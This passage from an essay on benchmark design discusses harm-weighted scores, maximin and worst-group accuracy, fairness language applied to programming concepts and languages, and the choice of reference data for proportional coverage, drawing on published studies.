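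O'Neill and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust the ratings of panel members who were consistently harsher or more lenient than the rest. This adjustment can't resolve a disagreement about whether depression or a broken hip is more critical to treat correctly. Surveying more practitioners would give a steadier average, but Brucia and colleagues report falling response rates to practice analysis surveys, and family medicine had the same difficulty with its surveys in the 1990s.

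For software, severity also depends on where the code runs. An unhandled exception may be a nuisance in a game and very expensive in a payment system, so a single severity score for "exception handling" averages over many situations.

However, designers often don't need an exact figure for severity to compare two models. Model A, which is better at loops, does less expected harm than Model B only if a failure on exceptions is less than 2.25 times as harmful as one on loops. Raters who put that ratio at 5 and raters who put it at 50 should both choose B. If credible estimates fall on both sides of 2.25, the designers can publish that threshold and let readers apply their own estimate. This works less well with 20 concepts, because designers would have to vary many severities at once.

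### Judging a model by its weakest concept

Maximin needs no severity ratings. It ranks models by their accuracy on their own worst concept, so B beats A by 80 to 40. The idea comes from John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, treat the difference principle as maximin applied in a particular context. They explain its advantage over strict equality, which a society can achieve by making everyone equally badly off. A benchmark that rewarded a small gap between a model's scores on its best and worst concepts would have the same fault. It would rank a model that scored 30% on everything above one that scored 80% on loops and 70% on exceptions, whereas under maximin the second model would rank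 higher.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, applied maximin to a practical problem. Researchers often had to choose between language models when each was better in some languages, and they usually chose the highest average without giving a reason. Choudhury and Deshpande reanalysed published results for four models from 2019 and 2020. They counted each language as one unit, whatever its number of speakers. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks, but maximin favoured another model, MMTE, on three of them:

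| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Recognising names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The case for maximin is very strong in the first row, where choosing MMTE lowers the average by 0.3 points and gains 27.2 points in the worst-served language. In the last row, maximin lowers the average by 7.1 points to raise the lowest score from 1.3 to 3.9. Both models are useless for recognising names in their worst language, so the change would help hardly anyone there and worsen results in many other languages. Maximin can't distinguish between these cases because it ignores every score except the lowest.

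Choudhury and Deshpande also give an argument for maximin that doesn't depend on Rawls. Suppose that nobody knows how users will divide their requests among languages, and that the designers want to guard against the least favourable division. For any one model, that division puts all the weight on its worst language:

minimum over all weights of Σ w_c × a_c = minimum over all concepts of a_c

The maximin score is therefore a lower limit on any user's success rate, even for someone who works in a single language or uses a single concept. Most users will do better. A designer who knows roughly which languages and concepts people use has less reason to prepare for the worst possible mix.

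Maximin also avoids the problem of near-duplicate entries on a list, because copying a concept doesn't change the lowest true accuracy. But dividing a concept more finely can lower the score. A model might get 80% on "exception handling" overall but only 30% on exceptions in asynchronous code, and its maximin score would depend on whether the designers listed asynchronous exceptions separately.

The models in that analysis are long out of date, but averages still hide differences between languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) studied 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that better overall performance didn't necessarily mean greater fairness across languages.

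### Worst-group accuracy and Rawlsian metrics

Machine learning researchers apply the same rule to groups of people or cases and call it worst-group accuracy. It can change how two systems compare. In the Gender Shades audit, Face++ was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than IBM overall, but both were least accurate for darker-skinned women, where their accuracies were almost identical, at 65.5% and 65.3%.

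Other researchers have used Rawls to decide which errors to count. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers choose and defend a conception of fairness before turning it into a metric. They illustrate this with earlier work by Buijsman, which uses the difference principle to choose the metric that most closely tracks what happens to the worst-off group. For the bank, that means comparing how often each group receives loans that its members can't repay. Equalizing approval rates could harm the group it was meant to help by giving more of its members debts they can't afford.

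The choice of Rawls's theory also needs a defence, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the earlier work relied on Rawls's influence instead of giving one. They argue that even within his theory, fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle in decisions such as hiring.

Hertweck and colleagues object to reading any group metric as a theory of justice. Most theories of distributive justice concern what individuals should receive. Real systems always depart from the ideal. In their view, group metrics are a way to check whether those departures fall more heavily on some groups than on others. On this account, worst-group accuracy is a reason to investigate a system when it is low, but it doesn't prove that the system is just, even when it is high.

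### The bias in the lowest score

Maximin, unlike averaging, tends to understate what it measures, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. Suppose that a benchmark has 20 concepts with 50 items each, and that a model's true accuracy is exactly 70% on all of them. Each measured accuracy will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points. The average over all 20 will be about right, but the lowest will nearly always be too low. On average it will be about 58%, which is 12 points below the true accuracy.

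The bias in the lowest score grows with the number of concepts and shrinks as each gets more items, though four times as many items only halves the error. With 100 concepts and 50 items each, the lowest score averages about 53%, compared with about 64% for 20 concepts and 200 items each. A harm-weighted average has no such bias if the designers fix the weights before they see the results.

This lowers the scores of consistent models most, so it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 90% on 19 concepts and 60% on the last. Its lowest score will almost always come from its one weak concept and so will average close to 60%, while the lowest score of the model above averages 58%. Maximin would tend to rank the second model higher, although its true accuracy on its worst concept is ten points lower.

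Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to look at languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any fairness rule, and to decide whether each test set is reliable enough to include. That is good advice, but it leaves open how low a score must be to count as evidence of a real weakness.

Confidence bounds can address that if they account for the number of concepts. A model whose true accuracy is 70% on every concept has about a 5% chance of getting 29 or fewer of 50 items right on a particular concept, and about a 62% chance of doing so on at least one of 20 concepts. The designers can keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% by flagging a concept only if the model gets 25 or fewer items right, but they will then miss some real weaknesses.

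Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each measured accuracy towards the model's overall average:

adjusted accuracy = m + r × (a_c − m), with r = V / (V + E)

Here m is the average over all concepts, V is the variance of the true accuracies between concepts, and E is the variance from having few items. If the true accuracies typically differ from the average by 10 points and the typical measurement error is 6.5 points, r is about 0.7. With an average of 70%, a measured accuracy of 58% becomes about 62%. If all the variation comes from chance, r is zero and the estimate for every concept is 70%.

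Examiners make similar adjustments to subscores, the results for parts of a test. Margolis and colleagues cite research in which adding information from the total score made subscores more reliable. But the adjustment also raises scores that are accurately low, which is a drawback for anyone worried about dangerous weaknesses. A model whose true accuracy on one concept is 40% would have an adjusted score of about 49% on average.

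When designers have the resources, it is better to collect more data on the concepts that look weak. They could test all 20 concepts with 50 items each, then write 200 new items for each of the three lowest and calculate accuracy on the new items alone. Bad luck in the first round doesn't affect the new scores, so a concept with a true accuracy of 70% will score about 70% on average in the retest, with a typical error of 3.2 points. This takes 1,600 items in total, while testing every concept with 200 items from the start would take 4,000.

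## Whether concepts can be treated unfairly

Weighting by harm and judging a model by its weakest concept both have moral appeal because of the people a model might hurt or neglect. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues instead apply fairness to concepts when they conclude that HumanEval and MBPP lack it. A Python closure has no interests, so nobody can literally be unfair to it. Calling a benchmark unfair to concepts might still express a complaint that some person could make, or it might just mean that the benchmark is unrepresentative.

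### How the term reached benchmarks

Much of the research on distributive fairness has been about work and pay. In 1965 the psychologist J. Stacy Adams published an influential account of equity theory, which describes how people judge whether they are getting a fair return. *Equity Theory*, a summary from Newcastle University, lists its elements as a person, someone else for comparison, and the inputs and outputs of each. Inputs include education, experience and effort, and outputs include money and social benefits. The person sees the exchange as fair when

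O_p / I_p = O_o / I_o

where O stands for outputs, I for inputs, p for the person and o for the other. Suppose a programmer earns $1,000 for 40 hours' work, or $25 an hour, while an equally skilled colleague earns $600 for 20 hours, or $30 an hour. The programmer will probably feel badly paid despite taking home more money.

The equation has the same form as Aristotle's, but Adams used it to explain behaviour. The inputs are whatever the person believes they have contributed. Someone who perceives an imbalance feels tension and tries to reduce it, for example by working less.

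Research on organisational justice grew partly out of this theory. *Organizational Justice*, by Colquitt, describes about four decades of work on how individuals react to decisions, procedures and authorities. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) define distributive justice as the perceived fairness of decision outcomes. Procedural justice concerns how people make those decisions, and interpersonal and informational justice concern how respectfully and truthfully they communicate them. Since these are all perceptions, researchers usually measure them by asking people.

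Software researchers then applied the idea to code review, in which developers inspect a proposed change, or patch, before it becomes part of a program. Yang (2016), in *Understanding Human Factors and Social Aspects in Modern Code Review*, invited 2,870 developers on OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, to take a survey. Among patch authors who replied, 15% perceived unfairness. They complained of delay, favouritism and nitpicking, and one wrote that easy bug fixes could wait nine months for approval. Among reviewers, 97% thought their own reviews were fair. The project's records partly supported the patch authors' complaints, since patches tended to wait longer when the author and the reviewer came from different organisations.

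Yang describes distributive fairness as a fair exchange between a contribution and an outcome. In code review, the outcome is the decision on a patch and the time it takes. Patches differ, so developers shouldn't expect every outcome to be equal. Daniel German, who sat on Yang's thesis committee, later led a study of fairness in code review, presented as organisational theory applied to open source (German, 2018). As summarised in *It Is Giving Major Satisfaction* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2024), the study's advice on distributive fairness is that reviewers should consider the value of patches, decide whether to prioritise important ones or treat all patches alike, and make sure newcomers are treated fairly.

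Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues cite the 2018 study for the principle that outcomes need not be equal but should be appropriate. They then take real-world usage as the measure of what is appropriate. The parts of the theory changed as follows:

| | Equity theory | Code review | Python benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Employee | Patch author | Knowledge unit |
| Contribution | Skill, effort, experience | A patch | Frequency in real projects |
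| Outcome | Pay, status | Decision and waiting time | Share of the benchmark |
| Evidence of unfairness | The employee's perception | Survey answers and review records | Mismatch with real projects |

Adams's equation can also be applied to concepts. If a concept's frequency is its input and its share of the benchmark is its output, the equation holds for every pair of concepts exactly when the benchmark has proportional coverage. Based on the published figures, the ratio of output to input in HumanEval is about 3.8 for data structures and 0.025 for exception handling, a roughly 150-fold difference.

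A pay gap of that size between colleagues would cause resentment and resignations. Yang quotes a developer who was so discouraged by the response to their first patch that they never tried again. In a survey of 108 software practitioners, Sesari and colleagues found that people who perceived more fairness at work were more satisfied with their jobs. Exception handling has no feelings, so if its small share does any harm, the harm must reach people in some other way.

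### A pattern without a recipient

Philosophical theories of justice also begin with people, although they don't depend on perceptions and so might seem a better basis for talking about fairness to concepts. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that contemporary theories of distributive justice all start from the equal moral worth of human beings, and disagree about what kind of equal treatment follows from it. The goods to be distributed are things that people can use to live well.

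Proportional coverage looks most like desert, the principle that people should get what they deserve. Kuppler and colleagues explain that, on this principle, people deserve something because of a property that others can judge good or bad, such as how hard they worked. Many philosophers add that people must be responsible for that property. The frequency of closures in real programs meets neither condition, because it is neither good nor bad in itself and it results from programmers' choices.

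Dividing a benchmark's score among concepts resembles the usual problems of distribution in that the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for loops leaves less for other concepts. It differs in that loops do not benefit from having a larger share.

A distinction from Hertweck and colleagues explains why the language of fairness still seems to fit. They define a distributive pattern as a rule for how to divide something, such as equally or so as to maximise the smallest share. The rule doesn't specify what is divided or among whom. A carpenter who stocks nails and screws in the proportions the work requires follows the same pattern as proportional coverage, but getting those proportions wrong would only inconvenience the carpenter, since nails and screws can't be treated unfairly.

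Benchmark designers can still borrow useful patterns from theories of justice, provided they check whether the reasons carry over. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. A benchmark with 40 items and ten concepts has a similar problem, since four items per concept can't measure any of them well, but it has no sharp threshold. For a model that gets half the items right, the typical error in measured accuracy is 25 percentage points with four items and 22 with five. That small improvement doesn't justify dropping two concepts, whereas saving eight lives might justify leaving two people without food.

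### Complaints that people could make

A benchmark's composition most affects the people who use the models, the people who develop them, and communities whose needs the benchmark might leave out. Each could make two different complaints about a score, that it is inaccurate or that it is unfair.

A user who relies on a misleading benchmark score can complain that it is inaccurate. For example, HumanEval lacks object-oriented programming, and nearly every professional Python programmer uses classes sometimes, so its scores mislead nearly all of them. They can complain that the benchmark is inadequate for their purposes, but not that it serves other programmers at their expense.

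The reverse can also happen, and a score can be accurate overall while its errors fall mainly on a minority. Take Model A again (90% on loops, 40% on exception handling), with nine users in ten who ask only about loops and a tenth who asks only about exceptions. The table gives the gap between A's published score and the success rate that each kind of user will see:

| Loops / exception handling | A's score | Error for loop users | Error for exception users | Average error |
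|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 90 / 10 | 85 | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The 90/10 benchmark slightly understates the success rate for nine users and greatly overstates it for the tenth, so the errors cancel out and the benchmark is unbiased. Equal weights spread the error evenly, but they make the score much less accurate for most people. Leaving out exception handling gives the smallest average error, so a designer who cared only about that average would ignore the minority.

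This is the kind of uneven error that Hertweck and colleagues want fairness metrics to detect. Whether the tenth user can complain of unfairness also depends on the circumstances. A user who could have looked up A's accuracy on exceptions has a weak complaint. The complaint is stronger if the designers published only the total and presented it as suitable for everyone, or if an employer or government chose the model and the user has no alternative.

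Developers have a different interest, because benchmarks rank their work. Software researchers often use "fair" in this sense. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, lists portability as a property benchmarks need so that they run on different platforms and give fair comparisons. It separately lists representativeness, which ensures that results reflect realistic use.

Suppose the organisers of a competition decide to give loops 85% of the weight after seeing the results for Models A and B, and A wins by 82.5 to 80. B's developers can fairly object to the procedure even if a later survey finds that loops make up 85% of use. If the organisers had announced the weights in advance, the developers could still argue that 85% was wrong, but that would be a complaint about accuracy. If organisers choose weights to favour a model, the weights are unfair to developers and may also be inaccurate.

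A dataset's composition can be unfair to communities in a more literal sense than it can be to concepts. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One explained that filters for text quality can remove African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it isn't "perfect English". A designer who drops nonstandard grammar as a concept also drops part of how particular people speak. If a benchmark leaves it out, a model can serve those people badly without getting a lower score.

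Zhao and colleagues found that curators also applied fairness to how a dataset is made, including what the workers who label it are paid, and to how it is released, meaning whether it is transparent and openly accessible. A benchmark could therefore match real frequencies and still be unfair to the people who built it. Some curators suggested measures of fairness such as demographic diversity, while others doubted that fairness could be measured.

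### Languages and their speakers

Language is the clearest case in which dividing a test among subjects also divides it among people. Most people depend on one or a few languages, so a model that does badly in Yoruba serves Yoruba speakers badly. Designers must decide whether to weight languages equally or by number of speakers.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built an index that allows either choice. They define the utility of a technology in language l, u_l, as its performance divided by the best possible performance. A language with n_l speakers gets the weight

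d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_j^τ

where the sum runs over all languages, and the index is the weighted average

M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l

When τ is 1, each language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers, so every speaker counts equally. When τ is 0, every language counts equally. Values in between are compromises. For two languages with 900 million and 100 million speakers, and utilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the results are:

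| τ | Weight of larger language | Weight of smaller language | Index | Weight of one speaker of the smaller language, relative to one of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.775 | 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 9 |

A second system with a utility of 0.8 in both languages scores 0.8 for every value of τ. The first system beats it only if τ is above about 0.63.

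The last column is the ratio of the two populations raised to the power 1 − τ. In the real world, one language can have a billion speakers and another a thousand. A τ of 0 then gives each speaker of the smaller language a million times as much weight as each speaker of the larger one, and a τ of 0.5 gives them a thousand times as much.

Blasi and colleagues describe both weightings as estimates of demand, calling them the demographic and the linguistic perspectives. Number of speakers is a reasonable first estimate of demand. But demand is very unlikely to be the same for a language with a thousand speakers as for one with a billion, so a τ of 0, which weights all languages equally, is better understood as a judgement about value. Someone could defend it by arguing that languages have value of their own, or that speakers of small languages have more at stake because they have fewer other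 services and their language may disappear. The second argument is about people and could justify giving each of these speakers some extra weight, but probably not a million times as much.

If τ is below 1, the index also depends on how linguists divide languages. Splitting a language into two equal halves multiplies its combined weight, relative to the other languages, by 2^(1 − τ), which doubles it at τ = 0, raises it by 41% at τ = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged at τ = 1. Blasi and colleagues assume that each named language has a standard form acceptable to all its speakers, which they admit is an oversimplification. But in their figures for spoken question answering, utility is about 10% lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

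They applied the index to six tasks, using results published up to 2021. Most tasks scored much better when speakers counted equally than when languages did. Speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, but for the vast majority of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. The question-answering benchmarks covered 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, so even perfect performance in all 17 would give an index of only 0.003 at a τ of 0.

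The choice of τ changed which languages offered the greatest gains. At τ = 1, these were populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At intermediate values, they were languages that were both populous and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. At values near 0, they were the languages of small communities, such as Itelmen and North Sami.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, used the index with τ set to 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers. It added a Gini index to measure inequality, since an average can be high while some languages do badly. That Gini index compares languages, while the first index weights them by their number of speakers. In the two-language example, the Gini index is 0.19 if each language counts once but only 0.05 if each speaker does. Measuring inequality this way therefore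 still requires a choice between counting languages and counting speakers. The disparities persisted in the multilingual models that Hu and colleagues studied in 2025.

Most programming concepts aren't tied to particular people in this way; no community depends on closures as Yoruba speakers depend on Yoruba. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues divided their 30 projects into those run by organisations and general-purpose utilities, and found no statistically significant difference between the two categories in the share of any knowledge unit. With so few projects, they could have missed some real differences. The median share of file handling, for instance, was 0.73% in one category and 1.41% in the other. Still, their results don't identify any group of programmers whom HumanEval treats worse than the rest. Some narrower concepts would be different, such as code for screen readers or for names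 in non-Latin scripts, because failures there would affect particular groups of people.

### Benchmarks as incentives for research

The best defence of talking about fairness is that benchmarks affect what researchers work on. Blasi and colleagues attribute the progress of language technology partly to standard benchmarks, the prestige researchers gain by improving results on them, and the money, data and ingenuity that follow. Research effort is scarce and eventually benefits people, so questions of distributive justice apply to it directly. If a benchmark's shares help to steer that effort, they affect how well technology serves different groups.

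Suppose a research team can spend a year raising utility in the larger language from 0.90 to 0.95, or in the smaller one from 0.40 to 0.60. With τ at 1, the first project adds 0.045 to the index and the second adds 0.020, so a team that wants the highest score will work on the larger language. With τ at 0.5, the gains are 0.0375 and 0.050, so the team will work on the smaller one, even though the languages and the work required are the same.

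The same reasoning applies to programming. If a developer raises a model's accuracy on exception handling from 40% to 80%, its score rises by 4 points on the 90/10 benchmark and 20 points on the 50/50 one. On HumanEval, the gain would be about 0.04 of a point if the score weighted each concept by its share of instances. Developers trying to raise that score would have almost no reason to improve exception handling, and this would hurt everyone whose programs fail badly when something goes wrong. This is a reason to include exception handling, but the people it would help are programmers in general and the users of their software.

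The evidence that a benchmark's shares influence where researchers direct their effort is only suggestive. Blasi and colleagues searched more than 60,000 research papers for the names of languages. The number of languages in a paper didn't predict how many citations it received, so researchers had little academic reward for covering more of them. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did, although output and number of speakers are closely related. These results show that attention was uneven and that citations did little to correct it, but not how research effort changes when a benchmark gives a language a larger share.

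Progress on inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word, is more encouraging. The UniMorph project set out to cover as many languages as possible, and results improved considerably over about seven years. Contributors had a direct incentive because they earned publications or co-authorship for their data. But Blasi and colleagues note that inflection needs only small, carefully prepared datasets, whereas translation and speech synthesis need a great deal of data and money. A larger share of a benchmark may not be enough to attract that data and money. The companies in the Gender Shades audit improved quickly, but apparently in response to a separate result for darker-skinned women. The weight of that group in the overall score may have made no difference.

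The incentive argument also doesn't support the standard in the 2026 code study. Proportional coverage rewards whichever improvement adds most to total success, as in the example with τ at 1. Someone who thinks badly served people should come first would want the benchmark to depart from real frequencies in those people's favour. If benchmark shares are a matter of fairness because they direct research, matching current practice needs a moral defence beyond popularity.

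### Whether validity is enough

The case for dropping fairness language is that validity (whether a score justifies a conclusion) already covers what matters. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues themselves raise concerns about accuracy when they warn that over-represented and under-represented knowledge units may bias an evaluation, and that the results may then not generalise to real software. Removing every mention of fairness would not change their counts of knowledge units, their new tasks or their comparison with real projects. *PROBE* calls for representativeness without appealing to fairness, and its argument is no weaker as a result.

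The word "fair" can also mislead. It probably encouraged the researchers to borrow the Lorenz curve and the Gini index from the study of incomes. But nobody benefits from an even spread of string manipulation over a benchmark's tasks, as people may from an even spread of income. "Fair" also sounds like a moral verdict, which may discourage designers from asking whether real frequencies are the right standard for their purpose.

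Researchers have raised similar doubts even about metrics that concern people. Kuppler and colleagues compared common fairness metrics for automated decisions with theories of distributive justice and found only partial overlap. Many of the metrics require that people who differ only in a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity get the same decisions, with the same chance of error, but don't specify how much anyone should get. They argue that metrics based on equality of opportunity are suitable when people should receive what they deserve, but not when the aim is to meet needs or help the worst off. A measure of distance between two lists of programming concepts is even less closely related to theories of justice than these metrics are.

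Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating prediction from allocation. An employment agency, for example, should predict accurately which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, and then decide fairly who gets a place on a training programme. Applied to benchmarks, this would mean judging the score by its accuracy and considering fairness only when someone uses the score to buy a model, award a grant or restrict a product. This separation works well for a company testing models on its own requests.

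Appealing to validity works less well for public benchmarks, where the choice of weights is partly a decision about people. In the two-language example, 0.85 is accurate for the average speaker and 0.65 for the average language. A validity argument can establish that each score supports its own conclusion, but not which should be the headline score. That matters because developers will work to raise whichever score the designers choose. Freiesleben and Zezulka make fair treatment of subgroups one of their conditions for acting on a score, but a theory of validity with that condition relies on a judgement about fairness and so can't replace it.

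## Choosing the practice that serves as the reference

Proportional coverage requires a frequency for every concept, but no concept has a single frequency. For example, how often Python programmers handle exceptions depends on which programmers a designer studies, which record of their work the designer uses, and what the designer counts and when. Different choices give concepts different weights, so two benchmarks can both match real-world practice and still rank models differently.

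Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular 50-year-old will live to 80 could look at all 50-year-olds, at those who smoke, or at smokers who exercise daily. The person may belong to all three classes, and each has its own survival rate. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem. He also argued that the basic notion should be conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. On this view, "the chance of living to 80" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that the person smokes".

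A model's real-world success rate is likewise undefined until we specify the mix of requests. For example, if Model A gets 90% of loop requests and 40% of exception-handling requests right, it succeeds 85% of the time when loops make up 90% of requests and exception handling makes up the rest.

### Whose practice

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues drew their 30 Python projects from a list that excludes toy, personal and academic software. The list had 46 suitable projects, 15 run by organisations and 31 general-purpose utilities. To balance the two types, they used all 15 organisation projects and a random 15 of the utilities. Organisations therefore run half of the projects in the sample but only a third of those on the list. They want benchmarks to match the real proportions of concepts, yet they gave the two types of project equal shares. They also take the median across projects, so a project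 with a hundred users counts as much as one with a million.

These choices are reasonable for someone who needs a model to work on professional software. By design, the list leaves out work like that of a biology student who writes short scripts to analyse data.

Which users a benchmark represents can matter more than which concepts it covers. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used logs of people working with coding assistants to define four types of user: non-coders, product managers, new developers and software architects. A language model then played each type while an assistant worked through a long programming project. On average, the assistants passed more than 75% of the tests of requested features when the user was an architect, and fewer than 25% when the user was a non-coder.

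The published score gives all four user types equal weight. If the success rate were exactly 75% for architects and 25% for non-coders, a company with nine architects for every non-coder would see a success rate of 70%, and one with the opposite mix would see 30%. Real non-coders may behave differently from a model's imitation of them, but the mix of users would still matter unless the gap between the two rates were much smaller.

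AI companies' statistics differ just as widely. In 2025, Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* put about 37% of conversations with its Claude models under computing and mathematical work. That same year, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, put programming at about 4% of messages. The two studies used different categories and units, but much of the gap probably comes from who uses each product. A general benchmark that matched Claude's figures would have about nine times as much programming as one that matched ChatGPT's.

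### Which record

Companies hold the fullest records of what people ask AI models to do, but outsiders usually see only summaries. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that companies may have put erotic conversations into a broad category such as content creation. If so, a benchmark designer who relied on the published categories wouldn't know about these requests.

The main public substitute, WildChat, comes from two free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI hosted on a website popular with AI developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat is useful evidence about chatbot users in general, but it is not a random sample of them.

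Public code has its own distortions. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DOMAINEVAL*, built a benchmark from 91 GitHub repositories in six domains. Their software kept only functions that came with tests, since it needed the tests to check models' answers. The results for two of the domains were:

| Domain | Share of repositories | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 16% | 69% |
| Cryptography | 21% | 4% |

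Zhu and colleagues explain that repositories for computation contain more functions and more tests. The item counts therefore reflect programmers' testing habits as well as the demand for computation. The models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 82% on computation and 33% on cryptography, so a plain average over items would have made the models look better than they were. Zhu and colleagues instead gave the six domains equal weight.

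A benchmark's scoring method can also limit which recorded requests it includes. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to AI agents, RealClawBench can keep a request only if someone can write a program to check the result. *K-Bench* uses judges instead, which preserves the mix of requests but makes the scores depend on the judges' reliability.

Sometimes no suitable record exists. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a test of logical reasoning with realistic language, but acknowledged that nobody knows the true distribution of such problems. They assumed that an ideal test would use each word about as often as general text does. They compared word frequencies in several benchmarks with those in a sample of Simple English Wikipedia, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

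Chung and colleagues' own benchmark scored 1.87, closer to Wikipedia than the five other formal logic benchmarks were, which scored between 2.77 and 6.28. Two older reading tests, ReClor and LogiQA2, were closer still, at 1.44 and 1.32, but Chung and colleagues consider both poor tests of logic. When they told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning, its accuracy on ReClor rose from 57.3% to 59.8%. Wikipedia is a sensible reference for vocabulary, but its word frequencies don't measure how often people need a particular kind of inference.

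### What to count

Even with the people and the record fixed, the unit of counting can reverse which concept is more common. For example, a project might have 100 files, of which 50 use a context manager twice each and five do all the networking, with 80 instances each. Context managers are then more common if we count files (50 against 5), but networking is more common if we count instances (400 against 100).

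| Concept | Instances | Share of instances | Files | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context managers | 100 | 0.5% | 50 | 50% |
| Networking | 400 | 2% | 5 | 5% |

Networking appears four times as often as context managers when counted by instances, but context managers appear in ten times as many files. The better count depends on how models fail. If a model makes occasional random errors, it will make four times as many with networking. If it can't use a concept at all, it will get 50 files wrong when that concept is context managers and only five when it is networking. The Python study counts instances, which suits random errors better than a complete inability to use a concept.

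Finished files are also only one place to count. Designers who care about programming could use at least four:

| Unit | What its frequencies describe | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finished files | The code that exists | Deleted code, and the difficulty of writing what remains |
| Changes to code | What developers are working on now | Stable code that people rely on but rarely edit |
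| Requests to AI assistants | What people want help with | Work that people do without AI |
| Developers' time | Where the effort goes | Quick jobs with serious consequences |

A fault in concurrent code might take two days to find and one line to fix. It would account for a large part of a developer's week, but only one change to the code and almost none of the finished file.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much developers' requests to coding agents differ from finished code. It draws on more than 229,000 prompts from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, followed by managing versions of the code with Git at 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging at 12.1% each. Another 31.5% fitted none of the researchers' categories. Requests for explanations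 don't appear in the finished files. HumanEval, which only asks models to write new functions, corresponds to about one prompt in eight.

Two teams can also take different references from the same log. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the same data. They kept only the first request in each session and removed anything that wasn't a programming task, which left 718 requests from more than 6,000 sessions. They sorted these into bug fixes and new features. This suits their aim of making an existing benchmark of such tasks more realistic, but it removes most of the variety that Baumann and colleagues found.

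Automated requests also complicate the choice of reference, because WildChat contains large families of nearly identical prompts from programs that label data or generate images. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) grouped prompts that began with the same 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. A program that sent 10,000 such requests then counts for no more than one that sent five. This is sensible for studying how people use chatbots, but a company that pays for every request might want all 10,000 counted.

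### How sampling changed a fairness measurement

The choice of reference also affects measurements of fairness between people. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a Google system that predicts whether items on a service break its rules and acts against those that seem to. They compared how often the system acted against acceptable items from different groups of users. When they sampled items in proportion to usage, the rate for one group was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else, and for another group 2.18 times.

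They also found that other ways of generating the evaluation data gave significantly different results. One reason was that the groups had different kinds of items, and one had more items near the limit of what the rules allow.

Suppose that a system wrongly removes 1% of clearly acceptable posts and 10% of borderline acceptable ones, whoever wrote them. If half of one group's acceptable posts are borderline, the group loses 5.5% of its acceptable posts. If only a tenth of everyone else's are borderline, they lose 1.9%. A sample that follows usage reflects what users experience, and in it the first group's removal rate is 2.9 times as high. The rates are equal in a sample with the same mix of clear and borderline posts for both groups, which tests whether the system treats similar posts alike.

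Beutel and colleagues therefore define a measure that requires researchers to state which feature they hold constant and how much weight they give each of its values. They call equal weights a generally good starting point, but suggest using a group's own frequencies when equal weights would misrepresent its experience. In their data, the gap was only partly explained by differences in how borderline the items were.

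### Occupations as the reference

A designer can avoid AI usage logs altogether by starting from the work people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and compared them with 1,016 US occupations. They used a language model to match tasks to types of work in a government database. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but make up only 7.6% of employment. Other fields where much of the work is on computers got very little attention:

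| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

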